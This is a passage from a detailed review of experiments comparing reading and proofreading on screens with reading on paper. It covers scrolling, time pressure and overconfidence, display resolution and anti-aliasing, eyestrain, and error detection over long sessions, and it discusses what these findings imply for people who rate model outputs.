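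Readers who scroll should therefore remember less clearly where they read something. To look back, they have to search for the passage instead of going straight to it, which takes time and attention. Some will search and lose track of the argument, and others will rely on memory. Both groups should find it harder to connect passages that are far apart. A paged screen keeps each sentence in a fixed place on its page but lacks the thickness of a book, so its effect should fall between those of scrolling and paper.

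The evidence for these steps is uneven. Piolat, Roussey and Thunin found that readers who scrolled were worse at locating information, which supports the first step. In the Norwegian recordings, students who scrolled looked back less often, but there may be a harmless reason for this. The link between looking back and understanding is the least certain. In the Norwegian experiment, students who looked back more scored only slightly higher, and the correlation (.15) was not significant. Sanchez and Wiley also offer an explanation that does not depend on position, which is that readers may pause less often to consolidate what they have read when there are no page breaks.

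If the explanation is correct, it should apply to some errors much more than others. Suppose the Harrow Street bridge is open only to pedestrians on page 2 of a report but carries trams on page 12. On any medium, a reader who remembers page 2 clearly will notice the contradiction, and one who has completely forgotten that page will miss it. The medium should matter most to a reader who vaguely feels that something is wrong and has to decide whether to go back and check. On paper, that reader may remember roughly where the bridge came up and find the sentence in a few seconds, but in a scrolling window may give up and read on.

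Scrolling should therefore have little effect on how many misspellings people catch, or on how well they catch contradictions between two sentences that are visible together. Its effect should grow with the distance between the conflicting passages and be larger for readers with low working memory capacity. It should also reduce d′, not just make readers more cautious about reporting errors, because it makes it harder to look back and check whether a suspected error is real. Readers who can't find a passage may report an error that isn't there, as the crowd workers in *Real-World Summarization* may have done.

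A search function could weaken or even reverse this effect. Someone reading on a computer can type "tram" and see every mention of the word, which is faster than leafing through twelve printed pages. Searching works well for names and numbers, but less well when two passages contradict each other in different words. Mangen and colleagues disabled searching on the Kindle, so their results don't show how people read when they can search. In a tool for rating model outputs, whether the text is searchable may therefore matter as much as whether it scrolls.

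Mangen and colleagues recommend an experiment that would come close to testing this prediction directly. Researchers would change details partway through a text, such as a character's name or the place of an event, and observe whether readers go back. Mangen and colleagues' own experiment, Sanchez and Wiley's, and the Norwegian one measured what people understood and remembered from a text, not whether they noticed contradictions in it. Proofreading experiments provide little evidence on this question because they have mostly tested surface errors.

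## Time limits and overconfidence in the learning experiments

Readers also decide how long to spend on a text and when they have understood enough. Someone who overestimates their understanding on a screen will stop too early and score lower, even if the screen is as easy to read as paper. Rakefet Ackerman, a psychologist at the Technion in Israel, has tested this idea with several colleagues since 2011. They compared readers who had a time limit with readers who set their own pace, and their first two studies gave opposite results.

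### Predicted scores and actual scores

*Metacognitive Regulation of Text Learning* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2011) used a procedure that several later experiments copied. Students read a text of 1,000 to 1,200 words on a subject such as coal-fired power stations. They then predicted what percentage of questions they would answer correctly, separately for details and comprehension. Immediately afterwards they took a multiple-choice test with five questions of each kind. Each student did this for six texts, either all on paper or all on a screen. The texts had the same layout and number of pages in both formats, and students could highlight passages and make notes.

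Overconfidence is the difference between what students expect and what they achieve:

overconfidence = mean predicted score − mean actual score

Suppose a student expects 70% on the details and 80% on comprehension, which averages 75%, and then answers six of the ten questions correctly. The student is overconfident by 15 points. A negative result means the student did better than they expected.

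Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in this measure, so a student can be wrong about every text and still have an overconfidence of zero. Ackerman and Goldsmith therefore also checked whether students gave higher predictions for the texts on which they scored higher. The correlations were weak on both media, averaging about 0.2 at most. The students evidently had little idea which texts they had learned best, although six texts of similar difficulty are a weak test of this ability.

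### Two studies with opposite results

In Ackerman and Goldsmith's first experiment, 70 humanities and social science students had seven minutes for each text. In the second, 74 students divided their time as they liked, within a loose limit of 90 minutes for all six texts and tests.

| | Screen | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Seven minutes per text: actual score | 61.0% | 60.7% |
| Seven minutes per text: predicted score | 71.0% | 65.6% |
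| Seven minutes per text: overconfidence | 10.1 points | 5.0 points |
| Own pace: actual score | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| Own pace: predicted score | about 74% | about 75% |
| Own pace: overconfidence | 10.4 points | 2.3 points |

The medium made no difference to scores when everyone had seven minutes. When students set their own pace, those on paper scored nine points higher, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. Ackerman and Goldsmith concluded that people can learn as well from a screen as from paper but regulate their learning less well on screen.

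Part of the gap in scores may come from screen readers stopping sooner. They spent 9.1 minutes on each text and paper readers spent 10.0, although this difference could be due to chance (p = .08). Paper readers took about three minutes more than those in the first experiment, who had seven, and scored 11.6 points higher. At that rate, another 0.9 minutes would have raised the screen readers' scores by between three and four points, less than half of the gap. Screen readers also seem to have gained less from the extra time they took, since they scored only 2.2 points higher than those in the first experiment. These comparisons are rough because the two experiments had different participants.

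Half of the students in the second experiment also paused every three minutes to predict their score. After the first three minutes, those reading on a screen already expected 48%, compared with 36% on paper. Both groups tended to stop once they expected a score of about 69%, so the screen readers do not seem to have aimed lower. But their decisions to stop followed their predictions less closely. They stopped at their highest prediction for 79% of the texts, compared with 98% for the paper readers.

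The evidence for overconfidence is weaker in the first experiment than in the second. Ackerman and Goldsmith describe the difference between 10.1 and 5.0 points as significant, but the statistic they report, F(1, 68) = 2.50, corresponds to a p-value of about .12.

Ackerman and Lauterman tested engineering students with the same texts in *Taking reading comprehension exams on screen or on paper?* (2012) and found the reverse pattern of scores. Students scored lower on screen than on paper under time pressure, but scores did not differ between the media when students set their own pace. According to Delgado and colleagues, screen readers under time pressure were also more overconfident, and only paper readers worked more efficiently under pressure than at their own pace.

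In a second experiment, Ackerman and Lauterman interrupted some students without warning after the same amount of time. *The screen inferiority depends on test format in reasoning and meta-reasoning tasks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports no gap between screen and paper readers in this condition. The gap appeared only when students knew the limit in advance and could plan for it. This is good evidence against explanations based on the display, because if glare or scrolling slowed learning, the screen readers should also have been behind when they were interrupted.

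### Preference for paper as an explanation

Different attitudes to screens may explain why the 2011 students did worse on a screen at their own pace and the engineering students did not. Lauterman and Ackerman (2013), in *Overcoming Screen Inferiority in Text Learning*, describe the 2011 participants as strongly preferring paper, while the engineering students were used to screens and preferred paper only moderately. Students who dislike reading on a screen might give up earlier when they set their own pace.

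A dislike of screens does not explain the results under a time limit. If it lowered scores, the gap between paper and screen should have been at least as large for the 2011 students as for the engineers with seven minutes per text, but the 2011 students had no gap. Knowing about the limit in advance does not explain the difference between the two groups either, because Ackerman and Goldsmith also told their students about it before they began.

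Chance could plausibly explain this half of the conflict. With 35 students on each medium, the 2011 result under a time limit had a margin of error of five to six points. A gap of three points, about 0.26 standard deviations on this test, could easily have gone undetected. The nine-point gap at students' own pace is harder to explain by chance, so preference could still matter there.

The support for that is indirect, however. The 2011 paper's evidence of a preference for paper is a separate survey of 126 people, 80% of whom said they would print an article they had to study. In *Children's reading comprehension and metacomprehension on screen*, 38 fifth graders each read two texts on paper and two on a screen. They understood more on paper whichever medium they preferred, although they took equally long to read on both. Children reading short texts may differ from students, but these children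 understood more on paper even when they didn't prefer it.

### The time limit in the 2018 meta-analysis

Delgado and colleagues tested the effect of a time limit across many more readers. The average gap was −0.26 in studies with a limit and −0.09 in studies where readers set their own pace (p = .04). On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is about four points compared with just over one. The larger gap under a time limit is consistent with the 2012 study but contradicts the 2011 one.

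This is modest support for an effect of time pressure, even before accounting for the number of moderators tested. A p-value of .04 for a difference of 0.17 implies a margin of error of about 0.16, so a time limit could add anywhere from almost nothing to a third of a standard deviation to the gap. Delgado and colleagues estimated that time limits explained only 5% of the variation between studies.

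The category of limited reading time is also broad, because Delgado and colleagues included any limit set by the experimenter's instructions. A generous limit that everyone met counted the same as one that cut many readers off. If only tight limits matter, the average effect across all limits would understate the effect of tight ones.

The meta-analysis is not an independent check on the experiments either, because Ackerman was one of its four authors and her group's studies fit its criteria for inclusion. Delgado and colleagues knew of no other researchers who had examined the time limit experimentally in a comparison of the two media, so in 2018 the experimental evidence that a limit causes the gap came from one group.

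### The shallow-processing account

Ackerman's group suggests that a screen acts as a cue for quick reading. People are used to reading news, email and short messages on screens, so they put in less effort there, often without noticing. The effect should be larger when something else about the task, such as a tight time limit, also suggests that quick reading is enough. Unlike the shallowing hypothesis about publication years, this account does not require readers to have changed over time.

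If the account is right, the gap should appear even when there is hardly anything to read, whereas explanations based on scrolling or tired eyes predict no gap in that case. *Generalizing screen inferiority* (Sidi, Ophir and Ackerman, 2016) used brief tasks to separate mental effort from the burden of reading. *Understanding metacognitive inferiority on screen by exposing cues for depth of processing* (Sidi, Shpigelman and colleagues, 2017) tested the account more fully, using logic problems of about 77 words, which fit on a screen without scrolling but are hard to solve.

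In the first experiment by Sidi and colleagues, people did worse on a screen only under time pressure, as the engineering students had with long texts. In the second, people had plenty of time, but the researchers presented the problems as a preliminary task. The gap returned on that task but not on the main one. In the third, each problem was just three isolated words, and people were again more overconfident on a screen only under time pressure.

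The second experiment matters most for the account because it produced a gap between screen and paper without a time limit, by making the task seem less important. The gap was absent in the main task, which came later in the session, so practice could also explain its absence. But the same problems had shown no disadvantage for screens in the first experiment, when people had enough time and nobody called them preliminary. The change in framing is therefore the more likely cause, although this comparison is between separate experiments.

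Wang and colleagues point out that, with ample time, participants in the first experiment solved more problems on the screen than on paper and did so more efficiently. This result is harder to explain by a cue that only reduces effort, which could make the two media equal under good conditions but could not make performance better on the screen. The participants were also unusual, with university entrance scores in the top 20%.

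The 2011 results also fit the account poorly. A seven-minute limit should have encouraged shallow reading on a screen, but it did not produce a gap. The account can explain the gap at students' own pace if the screen alone was enough to make them read quickly, but an explanation that allows for a gap with or without a limit is hard to refute. Ladislao Salmerón, another author of the 2018 meta-analysis, says in Tech & Learning's *Study* that researchers still do not know what causes screen inferiority.

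### Attention while reading

In most of these experiments, researchers infer shallow processing from low scores, but the account is meant to explain those same scores. Measuring attention during reading avoids this circularity. In *The inattentive on-screen reading* (2021), Pablo Delgado and Salmerón had 140 undergraduates read a text on paper or on a computer, with or without time pressure. Students reading on paper reported less mind-wandering under time pressure than without it, but those reading on the computer did not. Under pressure, the computer readers also understood less than the paper readers.

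This matches the 2012 study, in which people reading on paper adapted to a time limit and people reading on screen did not. It suggests that a time limit widens the gap mainly because it makes people concentrate harder on paper but not on screen. However, reports of mind wandering depend on people noticing that their attention has drifted, and they may notice this more readily on one medium than on the other.

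Brain recordings don't rely on such reports. Zivan, Vaknin and colleagues (2023) compared children's brain activity on the two media. They found a higher ratio of slow theta waves to faster beta waves with a screen than with paper, and they relate this higher ratio to lower attention. The result supports a difference in attention between the media, but not the specific claim that the difference depends on time pressure.

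### Practice, keywords and framing

If people read less carefully on a screen out of habit, a task that makes them read carefully should close the gap. Lauterman and Ackerman tried two ways of doing this with 80 engineering students. In one, students read six texts for seven minutes each and took a test after each one. On the first two texts, screen readers scored about 0.9 standard deviations lower than paper readers and were more overconfident. By the last two, screen readers had improved and the gap was gone, while paper readers scored about the same.

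In the other condition, students read two texts in a row. They then wrote four keywords for the first text, predicted their score and took the test, and did the same for the second. To choose keywords after a delay, a reader has to recall the main ideas instead of recognizing phrases just read. This condition showed no gap between the media, even on the first two texts.

However, the keywords did not raise scores on the screen, which were about the same as those of screen readers who took the test immediately without writing keywords. The gap closed because paper readers scored lower than those who took the test immediately, though this difference narrowly missed significance (p = .07). Lauterman and Ackerman suggest that the delay harmed memory on both media and that the keywords made up for this only on the screen, because paper readers were already reading in depth. The experiment could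 not test this explanation because it had no group that had the delay but wrote no keywords. There is better evidence for practice as a way to improve comprehension on a screen.

The benefits also depended on which medium people preferred. Lauterman and Ackerman (2014), in *Overcoming screen inferiority in learning and calibration*, found that practice closed the gap only among students who preferred screens. Writing keywords closed it from the start for both groups, but after some practice with this method, the gap returned among those who preferred paper. These subgroup findings need replication because the 2013 report had only about 20 screen readers in each condition, and dividing them by preference leaves few people in each subgroup.

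If practice works as it did on those six texts, people who do the same reading task every day might have no gap. But the students took a test after every text, which showed them what kind of understanding they needed. Everyday reading seldom includes such tests, so repetition alone may help less.

Framing would be the easiest remedy, since it only requires telling people that the task in front of them is the important one. Sidi and colleagues' second experiment shows that framing can matter for short logic problems, at least among people who are good at them. None of these experiments tested it on a long document, where a reader would have to keep up the extra effort for much longer.

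### Calibration and comprehension

Clinton's 2019 meta-analysis found that readers judged their own performance more accurately on paper, by about 0.20 standard deviations. They also understood more on paper, by 0.25 standard deviations, and the two findings may largely reflect the same difference. In Ackerman and Goldsmith's second experiment, students predicted scores of about 75% on both media, but the screen readers scored nine points lower and so were more overconfident.

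Lauterman and Ackerman also found that predictions stayed almost constant while scores changed with the medium and with practice. Screen readers improved over six texts without predicting higher scores, so their overconfidence fell only because their scores caught up with their predictions. The fifth graders' estimates of their own comprehension also did not vary with the medium.

People who understand less on a screen usually don't notice, but it may be misleading to say that the screen makes them overconfident. The best evidence that a screen raises confidence directly is the early prediction of 48% on screen compared with 36% on paper, but it comes from only 36 students, and the difference was no longer significant at later pauses. A reader's sense of having understood a document is still poor evidence that the screen did no harm. These experiments don't show whether the same is true of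 proofreaders' estimates of their own accuracy, because none of the students were looking for errors.

### Tests by other researchers

Wang and colleagues tested whether the gap depends on time pressure by having the same people answer with and without it. Thirty-four students in China answered 16 short reasoning questions on a screen and 16 on paper. Half of the questions had an obvious answer that was wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. Students gave a first answer within seven seconds, then saw the question again and could take as long as they liked.

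With unlimited time, students answered 53% of the misleading questions correctly on the screen and 73% on paper. They answered 75% of the straightforward questions correctly on the screen and 89% on paper. These gaps are large, and Sidi and colleagues had found an advantage for screens in the same condition. On the misleading questions, students were also overconfident by 36 points on the screen and 11 on paper. In a second experiment, students wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. They still scored higher on paper, but the accuracy of their confidence no longer differed between screen and paper.

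Each untimed answer followed a rushed guess at the same question, so the untimed answers still involved some time pressure. On paper, students changed 43% of their first answers to the misleading questions, compared with 29% on the screen. People may find it harder to abandon a hasty first answer when they work on a screen. That would fit the shallow-processing account and would matter to anyone who has to reconsider a first impression.

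The screen scores may also have been unusually low. Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues recruited 20 students online and gave them the questions without rushing them. These students, who presumably worked on a screen, answered 68% of the misleading questions and 87% of the straightforward ones correctly, which is much closer to the results on paper than to those on the screen. The scores in the screen condition may therefore have been lowered by something other than the screen itself, such as the software or the rushed first answers.

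*The Elimination of Screen Inferiority Effect on Second and Third Grade Readers* (2023), however, reports no gap between screen and paper among young pupils during the pandemic, and suggests that school closures may have played a part. This is some evidence that experience with screens matters, but beginning readers differ greatly from adults who read reports.

An earlier experiment with adults is more relevant. Subrahmanyam, Michikyan and Greenfield (2014) had 120 college students read an easy and a difficult passage on paper, a laptop or a tablet. Students who multitasked took longer to read, but neither multitasking nor the medium affected comprehension. If the students were evenly divided, there were 40 on each medium, and a comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of more than 0.4 standard deviations. The result is evidence against a gap as large as the one in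 Ackerman and Goldsmith's second experiment, but it is compatible with both the −0.09 that Delgado and colleagues found for self-paced readers and the −0.26 they found under a time limit.

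## Display quality in the IBM and Düsseldorf proofreading experiments

Proofreading experiments give more direct evidence on missed errors. Half of the 26 that Vitello reviewed come from John Gould and his colleagues at IBM. In 1984 they found that proofreading was over 20% slower on a monitor than on paper. They ran their later experiments mainly to explain this difference, but usually also recorded accuracy. *Why reading was slower from CRT displays than from paper* (Gould, Alfaro and colleagues, 1987) summarizes the work. Two longer papers from the same year also cover it.

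A CRT, or cathode ray tube, is the deep glass monitor that flat screens replaced in the early 2000s. A beam of electrons lights one dot after another on the inside of the glass. Each dot fades until the beam returns, so the picture can flicker. Most of IBM's monitors at the time showed green letters on a dark background.

### The search for a single cause

One of the two longer papers reports experiments to find a single feature of monitors that slows people down. The readers were mostly staff at IBM's Yorktown laboratory, with 6 to 12 people in each comparison. They proofread newspaper and magazine articles of up to ten pages for ten minutes and called out the errors they found. The articles had about one misspelling every 150 words, so someone reading 200 words a minute would come across about 13 in ten minutes.

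The results below come from the appendix to Vitello's review. An asterisk marks a screen result that differed significantly from ordinary print.

| What the researchers varied | Readers | Words per minute, paper | Words per minute, screen | Errors caught, paper | Errors caught, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper lying flat or standing upright | 12 | 216 | 185* | 61% and 67% | 65% |
| Shape of the printed page | 9 | 206 and 211 | 184* | 76% | 75% |
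| Ordinary print or photographs of the screen | 9 | 222 (print) | 165* | 85% (print) | 69%* |
| Type of monitor | 10 | 200 | 167 to 172* | 84% | 85% to 89% |
| Dark or light print, and shape of the page | 10 | 205 to 215 | 198 | 76% to 79% | 90% |

In every row of the table, people read more slowly on the screen than on paper, by between 3% and 26%. In another comparison, which measured only speed, six people read 149 words a minute on the screen and 200 on paper. Error detection was not consistently better on either. Readers caught clearly fewer errors on the screen in one experiment, slightly more in another, and considerably more in a third.

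No single suspected cause explained the difference in reading speed between screen and paper. People read equally fast whether the paper lay flat or stood upright, and light letters on a dark page did not slow them down. They read at nearly the same speed on three kinds of monitor. Gould and colleagues also ruled out age and experience with monitors.

In the most informative experiment, nine people proofread text on ordinary printed pages, on a monitor, and in photographs of the monitor. They read 222 words a minute from the printed pages, 165 from the monitor and 176 from the photographs. The photographs were on paper but showed the letters as they looked on the monitor, and they produced about four fifths of the slowdown. Flicker, emitted light and people's feelings about computers can therefore explain only the remaining fifth.

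The detection rates in the same experiment do not fit this explanation. Readers caught 85% of the errors in ordinary print, 82% in the photographs and 69% on the monitor. If badly drawn letters had caused the extra misses on the monitor, readers should have missed more errors in the photographs too.

Something else about the monitor may have caused the gap of 16 percentage points in errors caught, but chance is at least as likely. At 165 words a minute, a reader would have met about 11 errors in ten minutes, so the gap comes to fewer than two errors per person. In the article's other experiments, people using the same model of monitor caught about as many errors as on paper, or more. Vitello writes that Gould's team consistently found no significant effects on accuracy, but the review's own appendix includes this exception.

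The search may have failed because there are too many possible causes. Muter and Maurutto (1991), in *Reading and skimming from computer screens and books*, list 29 ways in which books and computer screens usually differ, from the shape of the letters to the posture of the reader. If several of these differences each slow reading a little, experiments that test one at a time on about ten readers are unlikely to identify any of them.

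### Dark-on-light text, resolution and anti-aliasing

In the other long paper, the IBM researchers looked for conditions under which people read as fast on a monitor as on paper. They first used the same typeface, letter size and layout on both, with dark letters on a light background, and then made further improvements to the display. Each text had about 1,000 words and six to nine misspellings.

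| Screen | Readers | Words per minute, paper | Words per minute, screen | Errors caught, paper | Errors caught, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same typefaces and layout as the paper | 18 | 220 | 209* | 69% | 70% |
| Higher resolution | 16 | 201 | 196 | 78% | 73% |
| Higher resolution and faster refresh | 12 | 206 | 204 | 81% | 79% |
| Dark or light letters | 15 | 252 | 233 to 254 | 75% | 72% to 75% |
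| Jagged letters | 15 | 262 | 240* | 77% | 65% |
| Smoothed letters | 15 | 262 | 252 | 77% | 73% |

Dark letters on a light background make a screen brighter. The pupils contract, which sharpens the image in the eye as a small aperture does in a camera. Muter and Maurutto list better acuity and less trouble with reflections among the benefits. A bright background makes flicker easier to see, but a higher refresh rate solves this problem. In the IBM experiment, people read 254 words a minute with dark letters and 236 with light ones when the contrast was fixed. When they could adjust the contrast, the speeds were 240 and 233.

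Resolution determines how many dots make up a letter. In 12-point Helvetica, a lowercase letter such as "e" is about 2 millimeters high. The monitor in IBM's 1984 study had 62 dots per inch, so that letter was about five dots high. It was about seven dots high on the higher-resolution monitor, which had about 85 dots per inch, and 19 dots high on the paper copies, which were printed at 240 dots per inch. When a letter is five dots high, an "e" and a "c" may differ by just two or three dots, which is a problem for someone looking for misspellings.

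Slanted and curved strokes look like small staircases on a screen if every dot is either black or white. Anti-aliasing smooths these steps by making dots along the edges gray, without requiring more dots. In the IBM experiment, anti-aliasing raised reading speed from 240 to 252 words a minute, and the remaining difference from paper was no longer significant.

The paper's title says that reading from CRTs can be as fast as reading from paper, but people still read 4% more slowly with smoothed letters on screen than on paper, and 8% more slowly in a later experiment. With 15 and 18 readers, neither difference was statistically significant. A 5% gap had been significant in the first experiment, so the results show that better displays narrowed the gap, but not that they eliminated it.

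Gould and colleagues called their conclusion tentative. They believed that dark-on-light text, higher resolution and anti-aliasing each helped, but they had not determined how much each contributed. The typeface had often changed along with these features, so they could not isolate its effect. They knew that the letters had become easier to tell apart, but not which process in the visual system was responsible.

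Other research gave more support to the general idea that image quality affects reading than to the importance of any one display feature. Jorna (1991), in *Image Quality Determines Differences in Reading Performance and Perceived Image Quality*, compared text on a CRT with photographs of text, using a physical measure of image quality. Reading speed rose with image quality on both, and people read the two equally fast when the quality was similar.

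Muter and Maurutto had people read short stories from a book and from a monitor with only 69 dots per inch and no anti-aliasing. They used dark letters, double spacing and a bold typeface to make the monitor text easier to read. The 12 readers averaged 199 words a minute on the monitor and 211 in the book, and understood the stories about equally well in both. A second experiment, with 18 readers and a slightly sharper monitor, also found no significant differences. High resolution and anti-aliasing may therefore be unnecessary if the text is clear in other ways, at least for reading stories, which requires less attention to individual letters than proofreading does.

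### Display quality and missed errors

The last experiment in the second IBM paper provides the clearest evidence that image quality can affect detection. Eighteen people proofread from three monitors, a good printed copy and a copy with badly distorted letters:

| Display | Words per minute | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Good print | 236 | 69% |
| Monitor with smoothed letters | 218 | 72% |
| Two ordinary green monitors | 189 and 207 | 64% and 63% |
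| Very poor print | 175 | 42% |

Readers caught significantly more errors on every monitor than in the poor print. Detection did not differ significantly between the monitors and the good print.

Coarse letters on a screen may also make readers miss some errors. Across the last two experiments, people caught 5 to 12 percentage points fewer errors on the ordinary monitors and with jagged letters than in good print. With smoothed letters, they caught 4 points fewer in one experiment and 3 points more in the other. But each person had only six to nine errors to find in a text, so with 15 readers the difference between two displays has a margin of error of around 11 points, even if all the readers are equally skilled. These experiments could detect the effect of very poor print, but probably not a loss of five points on an ordinary monitor.

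An experiment Ziefle published in 1998 did find a loss of that size. According to Vitello, 20 university students proofread popular science texts on paper and on a monitor set to either 60 or 120 dots per inch, with dark letters on a light gray background. Each text had seven pages, with one misspelling about every 120 words. The students read three texts on each display, so they had about 45 errors to find on each, several times as many as IBM's readers.

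The students caught 78.1% of the errors on paper, 73.2% at the higher resolution and 69.9% at the lower one. They also read more slowly on the monitor, at 182 and 179 words a minute compared with 201 on paper. All these differences from paper were significant, but the difference between the two resolutions was not. At the higher resolution, they missed about two more of the 45 errors than on paper.

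Ziefle's proofreaders did worse on screen than on paper at both resolutions. This is a problem for the image-quality explanation, because the sharper setting had more dots per inch than any of the IBM monitors with known resolution. Doubling the resolution closed at most 40% of the gap in detection. Ziefle thought the effect of resolution was hard to see because proofreaders use such different strategies, with some reading for meaning and others scanning for unfamiliar combinations of letters. That could explain why the two resolutions gave similar results, but not why both gave worse results than paper.

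### Laptops and tablets in Düsseldorf

Flat LCD screens removed several of these drawbacks. Their picture does not flicker, and they are usually brighter and sharper than CRTs. In *Lesen am Bildschirm* ("Reading on screen"), a University of Düsseldorf dissertation, Köpper (2015) tested whether any disadvantage remained. Köpper ran the experiments with Susanne Mayr and Axel Buchner. The three experiments described here had 59 to 70 people in each condition.

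Köpper counted each person's performance on only one medium so that people would not compare the two and try harder on the one that seemed more difficult. That extra effort could hide a real disadvantage. Most earlier experiments had the same people use both media, so they were open to this problem.

In Experiment 1, 70 people proofread seven short stories on a laptop and 66 proofread them on paper. Each story was about 870 words long and contained 16 misspellings and 14 grammatical errors, or about one error every 29 words. To find the grammatical errors, such as wrong verb endings, people had to follow the sentence rather than just look for odd-looking words. Participants had three minutes for each story and called out the errors with their line numbers.

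The score was the number of errors found minus the number of false alarms, and it averaged about 12 per story on both media. People read about 500 words of each story, which would have contained about 17 errors, so they caught roughly 70% of them, similar to many of IBM's readers. Scores on the laptop were 0.13 standard deviations higher, which could easily be chance. Given the margin of error, paper could still have an advantage of at most about 0.2 standard deviations.

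Experiment 3 used 14 stories and added a group who read on a dimmed laptop. Neither laptop group differed significantly from the paper group in speed or score. In Experiment 4, people read 20 shorter stories, with 20 errors each, on an iPad or on paper. The iPad group read faster, covering about 325 words in two minutes, while the paper group covered about 300. The iPad group also scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, but this difference was not significant. Part of the difference in scores may reflect speed, because someone who reads further meets more errors.

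The time limits make the equal scores more surprising. In Delgado and colleagues' meta-analysis, the gap in comprehension between screen and paper was larger when readers had a time limit. Köpper's readers typically got through little more than half of each story in the time allowed, yet those on the laptop found as many errors as those on paper. Proofreading may protect people from careless reading on a screen because it makes them look at every word. The frequent errors may also have kept readers alert.

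Köpper attributes the equal performance mainly to better screens. But the laptop had 128 dots per inch, hardly more than the 120 on Ziefle's monitor, so resolution can't explain why only Ziefle found a disadvantage for screens. The laptop's smoother letters and lack of flicker might explain it, as might people's greater experience with screens by then. The difference could also be due to the experiments' designs or to chance.

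Increasing the resolution further does not seem to help. In another of Köpper's experiments, people proofread on iPads with either 132 or 264 dots per inch. At the distance they chose, someone with normal eyesight can see the dots on the coarser screen but not on the sharper one. People worked equally fast and found as many errors on both screens, but they reported more headaches and muscle discomfort with the coarser one. Köpper suggests that performance stops improving at around 130 to 150 dots per inch. An ordinary laptop or tablet is about that sharp, so buying better displays is unlikely to help raters find more misspellings.

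### Eyestrain and the angle of the screen

The laptop caused more discomfort than paper. After Experiment 1, people rated seven symptoms of eyestrain, giving a total score between 7 and 49. The average was 16.6 after reading on the laptop and 12.1 after reading on paper, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The laptop readers were also more tired.

Many participants complained that the laptop was too bright. Experiment 3 tested this complaint with the dimmed screen, whose background was slightly darker than the paper. During the session, eyestrain rose by 5.9 points on the dimmed laptop, 5.4 on the bright one and 3.3 on paper. Brightness is therefore an unlikely cause of the extra eyestrain, although participants rated the dimmed screen as brighter than the paper.

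The angle of the display was another possible cause of eyestrain. The laptop screen stood almost upright, at 75 degrees to the desk, while the paper lay on a stand at 15 degrees. People look straight ahead at an upright screen, which exposes more of the eye's surface to the air and makes tears evaporate faster. People also tend to blink less at a computer. In Experiment 4, the iPad lay at the same 15 degrees as the paper, and eyestrain rose about equally on both, by 3.5 points on the iPad and 3.7 on paper.

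This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the angle made the difference. The iPad was also smaller than the laptop, and people read it from about 10 centimeters closer. No group read on an upright iPad or a flat laptop, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the angle from those of size and distance. Given the margin of error, the iPad could still cause up to 0.3 standard deviations of extra eyestrain, close to the 0.39 for the bright laptop in Experiment 3.

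There is also some evidence against the explanation. Köpper describes a 2011 experiment in which Chu and colleagues taped the printed text over the monitor, so that both were at the same angle. People still reported more blurred vision with the monitor, although other symptoms did not differ significantly. In *Paper vs. screen*, Nibaudeau and Poirel (2026) varied angle and medium separately and found no effect of the medium. However, their participants named large letters made up of small ones, which is very different from proofreading.

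The extra eyestrain did not come with more missed errors in these sessions or in an hour-long version. People's preferences were also a poor guide to their performance. After trying both, 108 of the 134 people in Experiment 1 preferred paper and only 10 preferred the laptop. IBM's readers had also preferred paper in all six experiments of the second paper, including those in which they did equally well on the monitor. Vitello suggests that such experiences may explain why many proofreaders believe they work less accurately on a screen. Someone whose eyes hurt after an hour at a laptop could easily conclude that they had missed more errors, especially as proofreaders rarely find out how many they missed.

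## Proofreading sessions of an hour and of a working day

The Düsseldorf readers' eyes hurt more after an hour at a laptop, but they missed no more errors. One explanation is that people can make up for a less comfortable medium by trying harder, at least for a while. If so, they would catch about as many errors on both media at first, but later miss more on the screen. This would matter more to someone who rates model outputs all day than to a participant in a ten-minute experiment.

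People may miss more errors as they tire on any medium. To test whether misses rise faster on a screen than on paper, researchers divide a session into periods and check whether the difference in misses between screen and paper changes from one period to another. Such a change is called an interaction of medium with time on task. Two experiments from the 1980s tested for it, with conflicting results. Köpper later ran an hour-long session on a modern laptop.

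### Fifty minutes on a green monitor

In 1987, Wilkinson and Robinshaw had people proofread non-fiction about the countryside in 50-minute periods. According to Vitello, 24 people aged 22 to 65 read on each medium, and five had some proofreading experience. The text contained misspellings, wrong capitals, and missing or extra spaces, with about one error every 95 words. Readers called out the errors on both media.

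They missed significantly more errors on the screen, and the size of the gap changed significantly during the session. Vitello estimated these figures from graphs:

| Minutes | Errors missed, paper | Errors missed, screen | Gap | Lines read, paper | Lines read, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 22% | 25% | 3 points | 145 | 110 |
| 11 to 20 | 25% | 33% | 8 points | 150 | 115 |
| 21 to 30 | 25% | 30% | 5 points | 150 | 115 |
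| 31 to 40 | 22% | 30% | 8 points | 150 | 115 |
| 41 to 50 | 25% | 38% | 13 points | 150 | 125 |

Accuracy hardly changed on paper, but on the screen a typical reader missed about 4 of 15 errors in the first ten minutes and 6 of 17 in the last ten.

The gap went from 8 points to 5 and back to 8 in the middle of the session, so it did not widen steadily, but changes this small mean little when the figures come from a graph. A significant interaction shows only that the gap was not the same in all five blocks. The case for a widening gap therefore depends mostly on the first and last ten minutes.

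Readers also seem to have sped up on the screen in the last ten minutes, from 115 lines to 125, while their speed on paper stayed the same. Multiplying the lines read by the density of errors and the detection rate gives between 10 and 11 errors found on the screen in every block, so in the last block people covered about 9% more text without finding any more errors. This looks like hurrying to finish, since tired eyes would be more likely to slow people down. But the gap in speed between screen and paper did not change significantly over the session, so this is only a possibility. According to Köpper, Wilkinson and Robinshaw themselves concluded that long reading is more tiring on a screen than on paper.

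### Six hours with clerk-typists

In the 1984 experiment that began IBM's research on the subject, Gould and Grischkowsky had 24 clerk-typists proofread for six one-hour periods on each medium. The half-dozen articles were each too long to finish in the time and contained about one misspelling every 150 words. Vitello gives the proofreading time as 45 minutes per article, while Köpper describes work periods of 50 minutes. Even in 45 minutes, a typist would have come across nearly 50 errors on the screen and about 60 on paper, so these detection rates are more precise than those from IBM's later ten-minute sessions.

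The typists missed 33% of the errors on the screen and 30% on paper. The difference was not significant, and it did not change significantly from hour to hour. Vitello's estimates, again from a graph, are about 30% on paper throughout. On the screen they are about 30% in the first, second and fifth hours and 35% in the others. Since the gap appears only after the second hour, it may have grown slightly over the day, but the estimates are in steps of five points, which is too coarse to show this.

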